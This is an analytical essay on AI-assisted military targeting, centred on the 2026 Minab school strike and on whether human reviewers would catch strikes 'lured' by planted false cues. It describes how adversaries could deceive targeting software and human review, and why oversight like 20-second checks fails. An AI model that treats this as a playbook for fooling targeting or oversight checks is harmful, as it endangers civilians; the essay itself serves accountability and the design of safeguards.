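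The school was also easy to find online. It had its own website and, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), appeared in Iranian business listings.

One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool with no link to MIDB, the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020.

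The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The playground markings were already visible a year earlier, so if the figure is right, out-of-date images can't be the whole explanation. Either the people who reviewed the images didn't look closely, or they had no reason to question a label that earlier reviewers had accepted.

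### The checks before the strike

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, describe how the United States normally checks fixed targets chosen well in advance. Other reporting adds some facts about Minab.

| Check | What it might have caught | What is known about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the target database | The new walls, entrances and playground | The analyst's note never reached the database |
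| Central Command's review of its target list, with military lawyers | A school listed as a military site | The site stayed on the list |
| A last look by reviewers 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Anything that did not fit the label | Normal practice, but no public record of what reviewers saw |
| Computer comparison of old and new satellite images | Changes to the site since the original entry | Unclear whether anyone asked for it |
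| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | An out-of-date entry | Unclear whether it took place |
| Review by specialists in civilian harm | Children on the site every school day | It did not take place |

Several of these checks could fail together because they relied on the same record. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will probably conclude it is a lawful target. That approval looks like a second opinion, but it adds no evidence about what the building is. The computer comparison could have caught the error, but by Albergotti's account reviewers normally ask for one only after noticing something odd.

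Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but any vetting that was done missed the school, even though it had a website.

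### What Maven did

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a Palantir conference in March that American forces used Maven to track enemy positions and plan attacks in the Iran war. Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarised documents inside the system. According to press reports cited by The Decoder, Maven and Claude together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

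It is less clear whether Maven suggested this target. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound had probably been on a list for years. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. Both could be true if Maven took the site from the existing list and recommended it for that day's strikes. The software would then have repeated an old human error.

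Nothing published so far suggests that a classifier mistook the school for a naval base. A person had written the wrong label years earlier. Air Force Times mentions Minab alongside Pentagon figures from 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, but those figures measure image recognition. Kwik's turtles would also exploit weaknesses in image recognition, rather than the much more ordinary problem of a wrong label.

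### People, old data or AI

In March, Albergotti reported that people were to blame for the strike because analysts had either missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He argued that AI would probably not have made this error because it can take in far more information than a human team. *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*, an Associated Press report published by WRTV the same month, said that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used coordinates based on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

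In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry agreed that old data was a cause but added two others, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. Maven had reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes, and some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the entry for Minab. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, also lists excessive trust in AI among the causes.

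The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both trace the false label to people, and Albergotti also worried that reviewers might not keep up with the number of targets AI produces. They disagree about whether AI counts as a cause when it failed to catch someone else's mistake. If staff checked less carefully because they thought Maven was checking for them, AI probably was a cause. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, still goes too far, since the officials described several failures together and the Pentagon has published nothing.

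Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This doesn't address the officials' point that users believed the software did something it didn't do, though it may be a fair account of what the company had promised.

Some evidence suggests that staff cuts contributed to the strike on the school. A 2022 Pentagon strategy had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, which might have identified the school. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration ended that programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the following year, though they were speaking generally. The wrong entry also went uncorrected during the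 three years the programme was running. But no attack on Minab was imminent then, and a check done while planning one would have had a better chance of catching the error.

The rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours cannot by itself explain a strike that came an hour into the campaign. If time pressure contributed to the strike, it must have done so earlier, after the order for a large assault in late February left staff little time to finalise their target lists.

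Much of this account could still change if the Pentagon publishes its report, which officials told Bloomberg had been nearly complete for months. In late October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision to strike, but he was speaking as an outsider. The published accounts also do not establish which images reviewers saw or exactly what Maven recommended.

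### Blaming Iran

Claims that the Revolutionary Guards had bombed the school themselves spread within days, and by 2 March New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) had rejected them. Trump still blamed Iran, and on 9 March he said it might have Tomahawks, without explaining how it could have got them. He later said he wasn't certain who was responsible and would accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation.

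The Bosnian Serb army had made much the same accusation against its enemy after the Markale market massacre. At Minab, unlike at Markale, the weapon used was nearly conclusive evidence against the accusation, because Iran is not known to have Tomahawks.

The military also knew more than the president's statements suggested. An American official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Trump's government could have corrected him, but these reports don't prove that he knew the United States was responsible when he blamed Iran.

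By 12 March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public (2026). That month, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how far the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran and whether it would investigate Minab as a possible war crime. At a hearing on 19 May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). He conceded that the attack on the school "correlated" with an American strike. Five months later, the inquiry was still unpublished and Washington had not formally accepted blame.

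### Iran's use of the deaths

Middle East Eye reported that Iran called the strike an "unforgivable" war crime. In a legal paper, Iran's Foreign Ministry argues that the school could never have been a lawful target and quotes Human Rights Watch's call for a war crimes investigation. The ruined school has become a memorial. In September, Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, publicised the leaks from the American inquiry in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026).

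This is lawfare in Dunlap's neutral sense, and most of the legal complaint seems correct. Iran controlled access to the site. Foreign news organisations needed explicit permission to report, and AFP could not reach the site in early March to check what had happened, according to Space War's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026). But satellite images and the type of missile supported the central accusation independently of Iran.

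Iran's conduct before the strike also drew criticism. Amnesty International urged the authorities to move civilians away from military sites as far as feasible, which is the duty Boothby describes for the side under attack. A school beside a base puts children at risk even if nobody intends to use them as a shield. There is no sign that anybody intended this in Minab, and UN investigators found no evidence that the military used the school.

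### The UN's war crime finding

Those investigators were from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. In a report dated 14 September, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in the city of Lamerd on the same day as the Minab strike, for which Central Command denies responsibility. The mission found that at least 178 people died in the two strikes, including 22 in Lamerd, according to The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That leaves at least 156 for Minab, though EconoTimes reports the mission's figure as 157.

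The guided missile hit the building it was aimed at, and according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. The mission called the strike indiscriminate because the Americans had chosen the building without properly checking what it was. It described this failure as "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that they had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian.

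The mission did not say that the Americans wanted to kill children, and recklessness is a lower standard than that. The judges in Galić's trial had likewise held that an attacker could act "wilfully" by being reckless. But the mission needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", which is less proof than a criminal court requires, and it worked without American help. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

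The finding of recklessness depends partly on what the Americans knew about the quality of their data, which an outside body can only infer. The inference is reasonable given the public facts that the military had known about problems with its database for years and that the school was easy to find.

### More AI in the checks

Central Command responded by working with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more open-source information, and staff must do more to update the information on planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

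Palantir said the new functions would "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan treats this as close to an admission that Maven had been inadequate, which is a little unfair, because a company can add a safeguard after an accident without having been at fault. But Palantir's statement does suggest that the check some staff had expected from Maven in February was technically possible.

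The changes fit the failure at Minab well. A program that compared the target list with public maps would probably have found a school where the database listed a naval facility. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so people have to act on the warning and fix the entry. Otherwise the same wrong label could appear in the next plan.

These measures would help less against a lure. An automatic cross-check works when the false label conflicts with something visible, such as a playground. In the al-Jadida house in Mosul, the families were indoors, and no public listing would have shown them. Using more open-source information also gives an enemy more places to plant false information. And if Maven's users trusted it to catch errors before it was built to do so, they may trust it even more now.

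### What an adversary might learn about the payoff

A government that only wanted to embarrass the United States could find Minab encouraging. Without any deception by Iran, the deaths became a focal point of the war, led to a UN finding of a war crime and were still in the news seven months later.

The military reward is much harder to see. Unlike Alpha with its sentry guns in Kwik's story, the Americans kept Maven after Minab and expanded it, and the war continued. These events give an adversary little reason to think it could scare the United States away from automated targeting.

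Iran's diplomatic gain was also limited. The same UN report accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity for its violent crackdown on protesters, so Tehran could not easily endorse the whole report.

Minab also makes a lure look more rewarding than it would be. Iran could publicise an American mistake without having a plot of its own to hide. A government that had planted a cue to draw the strike would have to hide that from foreign intelligence services and the victims' parents. Its planners would also have to accept the deaths of more than a hundred of their own country's children, which most governments, though perhaps not all, would find repellent.

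Washington probably made the deaths more useful to Iran by first blaming Iran and then staying silent. This gave journalists the denial to investigate as well as the strike. A prompt and honest account might have shortened the news coverage of Minab, much as ISAF's approaches to families it had harmed may have limited the damage in Afghanistan. It would also have protected American credibility. The United States wrongly accused Iran of firing the missile, so it will have trouble persuading anyone in a future case that an enemy really did set a lure.

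### If somebody had planted the cue

The wreckage, the missile and the dead would look the same if Iran had deliberately fed the Americans false information about the building. *The day the Iran war reached a school in Minab* (Sinaiee, 2026) describes some details that would then look sinister: children were still in class an hour after the war began, the government restricted access to the site, and surveillance footage of the strikes came out only a month later. All of these have ordinary explanations, and none would be good evidence of a lure without further evidence.

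The stronger evidence suggests there was no lure. The false label came from an American record that had probably once been accurate. The school was identifiable from its painted walls and website, which a side setting a lure would want to hide. The Trump administration also had a strong incentive to say it had been tricked. It tried instead to blame Iran for firing the missile, which was much harder to believe, and the published coverage doesn't report it later claiming that it had been baited.

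According to *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters article carried by Ynetnews, the UN mission's report says the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This leaves a small possibility that the strike was lured, because a planted report of that kind would be a plausible lure. But the other accounts of Minab don't mention the commander, and the claim fits poorly with the building having been on a target list for years. If the Americans did have such intelligence, it may have been an honest mistake or out of date. Reuters does not say where it came from.

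Only the American files are likely to show who supplied each piece of intelligence, when it arrived and whether anyone checked it against a second source. Those records matter because examining the ruins would not have revealed the analyst's note from 2019, which explains how the Americans could have had the right information and still hit the school.

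## Whether human reviewers would catch a lured strike

Someone watching the road in Kwik's story would see villagers carrying toy turtles, however the sentry guns' software classified them. This is the main reason to think human review would stop lured strikes. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini make this argument in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (2022), named after an experiment in which slight changes to pictures of school buses made a classifier label them ostriches. No human operator would make that mistake, so a person who has to approve each attack can act as a "fail-safe".

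Human review helps when people and classifiers make different mistakes. It is a strong safeguard against an adversarial object such as the turtles, but it doesn't help much against a cue that would fool anyone.

### When the reviewer sees only what the machine saw

Gunfire from a rooftop appears hostile whether a soldier or a sensor detects it, and a false tip can mislead a human reviewer just as it can mislead an automated system. At Azizabad, a chain of people approved the raid based on what informants had told them.

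A reviewer may also have no direct view of the target. If the officer in Kwik's story sees a map, a marker and the words "armed group", he can no longer see the turtles. In a December 2024 investigation of Israel's targeting, The Washington Post found that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but the commanders were not told there was a difference.

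Software that explains its recommendations would help reviewers, unless the explanation is also false. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which a doctored picture of a truck left the classifier's answer correct but made its explanation rely entirely on the cloudy sky. A reviewer would notice an explanation that was so obviously wrong. But Amoroso and colleagues warn that attacks on decision-support systems could also produce false information or wrong reasons for a recommendation, and some of those might sound sensible.

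Software can also affect a decision earlier, by filtering what reaches the reviewer. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A commander with automation bias sees several options and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. If the software has already removed the alternatives, even a sceptical commander has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

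### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine could change people's minds. They ran two experiments with 558 participants (135 students in a laboratory and 423 adults online). Each participant controlled a simulated armed drone and saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire or withdraw.

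The robot disagreed with participants at random half the time, whether or not they were right, and had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes. Participants still changed their answers in 58.3 per cent of disagreements in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online.

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a summary from the researchers' university, reports that accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The detailed figures compare people's first and final answers in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online, the latter below chance. Across all rounds the loss was roughly half as large, because people nearly always kept their answers when the robot agreed. The robot's agreement also made them about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although it carried no information about whether they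 were right.

Participants who first thought they had seen civilians were less willing to change their minds than those who first thought they had seen enemies. This is mildly reassuring, because a lure has to change a reviewer's judgment from civilian to enemy.

The participants had no military training, and the task was in effect a memory test. They could not look at the symbol again, replay a video or ask a colleague. Before the robot spoke, their average confidence was only about 55 out of 100, and the less sure they were, the more readily they deferred to it. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task difficult and say it does not resemble real targeting. Their results therefore apply best to reviewers who have little evidence of their own, such as those who see only the machine's summary.

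### Tests on cadets and soldiers

Two studies from 2026 tested military personnel and found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from their wings and tails. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who took the same test in 2022.

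In the easier rounds, where the picture was clear enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public in 18.2 per cent. The second pair of figures is the better guide here, because a successful lure makes the AI's advice wrong.

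Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, an example of algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of a machine. This figure is probably inflated, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and changed nothing would then count as having rejected good advice. The analysis has 516 rounds, close to the 519 or so expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds).

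But human review can add errors as well as remove them, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust automated systems, can be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, in 8.5 per cent of trials against 4.6 per cent. Trusting a well-tested system more is usually sensible, but a lure may make even a good system fail. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones. A reviewer who has seen the software get hundreds of targets right may be badly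 prepared to spot a target that an enemy has planted.

The second study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to real operations by using a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants approved strikes more readily if an intelligence officer, rather than software, had supplied the information, especially when heavy collateral damage was likely. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that giving them more detailed information closed the gap. He found no automation bias but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

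These results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a machine recommends, but weaker evidence that they would catch a lure. The Israeli study measured willingness to approve a strike, and a reviewer who is generally wary of software will refuse some real targets along with some false ones. His wariness would not help if the false information came from a human informant, whom he would trust more. The extra detail that restored people's trust in the software could also be false.

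The cadets did have to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but they had a genuine picture to check it against. None of these experiments gave reviewers evidence planted by an enemy.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Reports from Gaza on Lavender, Israel's system for scoring people as possible militants, suggest that review can be much weaker in war than in an experiment. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the original account by the journalist Yuval Abraham. One of his sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target early in the war, just to make sure the target was male, and said people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

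*Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Abraham's sources said Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 people and that Israeli intelligence knew it was only 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Checking that a target was male would have saved only the women and girls among them. Meyer notes that the sources were anonymous and that his magazine, *Fortune*, could not verify their accounts.

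The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects this account. In its published reply, updated in October 2026, it calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that being listed in it is never enough to make someone a target. It says an analyst must examine the evidence, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike.

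In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, argues that the accounts are compatible because the IDF's reply describes the rules and Abraham's sources describe what people did. He notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. It also announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour, and he doubts that its lawyers could have reviewed targets properly at that speed. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that not every target file needs a lawyer's review and that Elliott had relied too heavily on unnamed sources.

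The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and found that vetting a target took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but they needed only one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration needed was that the target was male.

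Citing the Post's investigation, Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the problem to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The investigation partly supports them, but it also supports the claim that some checks were extremely cursory. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully test the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. The most likely reading is that review varied a great deal and that some units nearly stopped doing it early in the war.

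None of these accounts alleges that Hamas planted data to get civilians killed, but a reviewer who checks only a target's sex would miss any lure that made a male civilian look like a fighter.

### Maven in Somalia and Syria

If human reviewers reliably caught the software's mistakes, civilian harm should not rise when an army adopts automated targeting, other things being equal. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm rose after American forces brought Maven's algorithms to Somalia in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it.

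Other factors probably differed, though. The number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the fighting itself can all affect civilian harm. The number of American strikes that used Maven is still classified, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. The Intercept's version is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which readers could easily take to mean that AI caused the deaths. Shabibi's narrower point, that there is no evidence for the claimed improvement in accuracy, is easier to defend.

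Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which a person made the final decision. In October 2019 American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most surveillance was trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

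It is unclear what else the commander knew about the vehicle. If he had only Maven's detection and a few seconds of video, he was in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has published a rate at which reviewers catch lures. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are lures and the rest are genuine. A reviewer with independent evidence catches 70 per cent of the lures and lets 6 through. A reviewer who sees only the machine's evidence catches 10 per cent and lets 18 through.

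Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person brings something new:

| Who reviews the 1,000 targets | Lures caught | Lures that go through |
|---|---|---|
| One person with only the machine's evidence | 2 | 18 |
| One person with independent evidence | 14 | 6 |
| Two people who share the same independent evidence and miss the same lures | 14 | 6 |
| Two people with separate independent evidence, each catching 70 per cent | About 18 | About 2 |

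The checks at Minab resembled the third row in one respect, since several of them relied on the same record.

Reviewers who check independent evidence may also refuse some genuine targets. Suppose that such a reviewer wrongly refuses 49 genuine targets, or 5 per cent of them, and approves 6 attacks on civilians, while a less careful reviewer refuses no genuine targets but approves 18 attacks on civilians. In 1,000 decisions, the careful reviewer makes 55 mistakes and the less careful one makes 18. An army that graded reviewers on overall accuracy would give the careful one 94.5 per cent and the less careful one 98.2, even though the less careful one approved three times as many attacks on civilians.

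The careful reviewer would also seem to raise false alarms often, because only 14 of the 63 targets he refused were lures. A commander who saw these figures without knowing which targets were lures might decide that review was mostly a hindrance.

### What makes review effective

To catch a lured strike, reviewers most need evidence that did not come through the same channel as the cue. The IDF's earlier rule requiring two pieces of human-derived intelligence was a version of this, although two informants can repeat the same lie. For a building, independent evidence might be recent video or a call to someone who knows the street. The evidence should also show who else is in the building. In the al-Jadida strike in Mosul, better proof that the snipers were real would not have shown that there were families downstairs.

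Reviewers also need to know where each piece of evidence came from, or they may count the same finding twice.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite a study in which similar measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. But their own participants gave an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first probably helps only if the reviewer has solid evidence to consider.

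Training may help too. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which could explain why they followed bad advice less often than the public did, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds and differed from the public in other ways.

A reviewer who has doubts must be able to stop or at least delay the strike without damaging his career. The Washington Post describes how even analysts with good evidence can go unheard. Two former military leaders said that a growing emphasis on technology had weakened Israeli intelligence's "culture of warning", in which junior analysts could easily take concerns to top commanders. Before the attack of 7 October 2023, an experienced analyst found Hamas's plan for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with her unit's commanders in time.

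An army can find out whether its reviewers catch lures only by testing them. It could add false targets to exercises without warning the reviewers and count how many they refuse. This would replace the made-up 70 and 10 per cent with real figures and give credit to careful reviewers, who would be marked down on overall accuracy. The tests would need to include evidence that convinces people, because using only errors that people easily spot, like the ostriches and turtles, would make review seem better than it is.

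*AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that military units appoint officers to document flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users, as the services already do for other mishaps. Amoroso and colleagues support a proposal that autonomous weapons automatically record how operators were involved in each attack. If similar records were kept for decision-support systems, investigators could see how long a reviewer spent on a target and what was on the screen.

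### The cost in speed

Careful review takes time, and armies bought automated targeting systems largely to save time. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded the Israeli intelligence unit that developed Lavender, wrote in a book that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in choosing targets. A former Israeli chief of staff boasted that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 worried that targeting may outpace people's ability to check it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

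The Post's range of vetting times gives a rough idea of the staff needed. Checking 1,000 targets for three minutes each takes 50 hours, which two or three people working around the clock can do in a day. At five hours each it takes 5,000 hours, and finishing in a day would require more than 200 people on duty at all times. That would cancel much of the staff saving that makes a system like Maven attractive.

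Reviewers don't need five hours for every target, and sometimes they have less than five minutes. Troops under fire, like those at Azizabad, may need help before anyone can look for a second source. A strike on a building that has been on a target list for years can usually wait, so the slowest checks would do the least harm there.

An army could also propose fewer targets. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have considered a rule that would limit strikes assisted by such systems to high-value targets. They wanted to limit destruction that the law now permits, but a shorter list would also give reviewers more time for each target. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that the rule would fail if it encouraged defenders to hide more of their forces among civilians.

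## Whether human approval makes a lured strike look legitimate

If an officer approves a strike on a house because of a planted cue, and everyone inside turns out to be a civilian, both sides can use the officer's approval. The attacker can say that a responsible person checked the evidence and made an honest mistake. The side that set the lure can say that a person chose to bomb a house full of families, which may sound worse than a machine fault.

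### What the law asks of the attacker

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the rule is probably also customary law, so it would also bind states outside the protocol, such as the United States, and apply in civil wars. On Wolf's reading, an army must carry out a check if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden, such as delay or extra staff, so not every possible check is required.

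Lawyers judge such a strike by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* calls this a relatively subjective standard that leaves commanders considerable latitude. In a famous precedent, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to attack. An officer who falls for a good lure can make a similar argument and add that the enemy worked to create the mistake.

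It is less clear how careless an honest mistake can be and still be excused. The statute of the International Criminal Court recognises mistakes of fact as a defence, but *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* notes a dispute over whether the mistake must also be reasonable. Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The UN mission assumed that it was in its finding on Minab, but *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) treats the question as unsettled.

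Even if the officer is innocent, the army may have failed in its duty. Wolf quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor. The committee said that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system" and have his forces use the technical means available to identify targets. The relevant failure could therefore have happened months before anyone approved the strike. The state also remains responsible, and *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that this is so even for autonomous weapons, because a commander must authorise their use.

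Human approval has no special legal force in Wolf's account. The reviewer is there to catch civilians whom the software has wrongly classified as targets. If the reviewer catches none, the file contains a signed approval, but the review has not protected any civilians.

### Relying on a system that an enemy can fool

The first precaution Wolf suggests for such software is to measure how often it labels civilians as targets. Suppose it proposes 1,000 targets. If 200 are wrong, a check that halves the errors prevents 100 mistaken attacks. If 10 are wrong, the same check prevents only five, and a commander might reasonably decide that the check isn't worth the delay.

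An enemy who sets lures can make that calculation wrong. Software often has to rely on signs that are only correlated with being a fighter, such as a uniform or frequent changes of phone. A lure gives civilians one of those signs, so an error rate measured without lures may be far below the actual rate. If an army learns that its enemy has started using lures in one district, it may now have to carry out a check there that it could reasonably have skipped a month earlier.

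Armies can no longer claim to be unaware that automated targeting can be deceived. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett warn that adversaries may manipulate signals to "trigger false positives", and add that relying on AI does not absolve commanders. But not every use of such a system is unreasonable, since informants and pilots can be fooled too. The complaint against an army is stronger if it knew of a particular weakness or trap and had time to address it.

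The coalition in Mosul may have been in that position, since its spokesman said it already suspected baiting. A commander who knows of this tactic has to expect families downstairs and count them when judging whether an attack would be proportionate.

Minab raises a similar question about a weakness that nobody had planted. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that commanders should have known of the risk because analysts had flagged doubts about the school. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a documentary that targets were due for revalidation every three to five years. He said that staff routinely warned of records that had gone years without review, and that leaders found this acceptable. He is one witness, but if he is right, the agency had knowingly accepted the risk. That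 counts more against the agency than against the officer who approved the strike, who may never have heard of the analysts' doubts.

Woodcock and Dorsey also fear that speed will change what counts as reasonable. They cite reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of a recent campaign. If that pace becomes normal, a very brief check may start to look like the most that is feasible. The standard is flexible enough that this could happen. But an army that chooses when to open a campaign also chooses its pace, so haste should be a much weaker excuse for it than for troops under fire.

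### The reviewer as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who supervise automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish names these operators after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. This was a serious error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident "primarily on human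 error".

The rules for certifying a system can have the same effect. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working properly if it hands control back to the pilot with the specified amount of time to spare. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected as designed. By the logic of certification, only the pilots could have failed. Targeting software that officially only recommends targets has a similar advantage, because the decision to attack belongs to the officer, however bad the software's advice.

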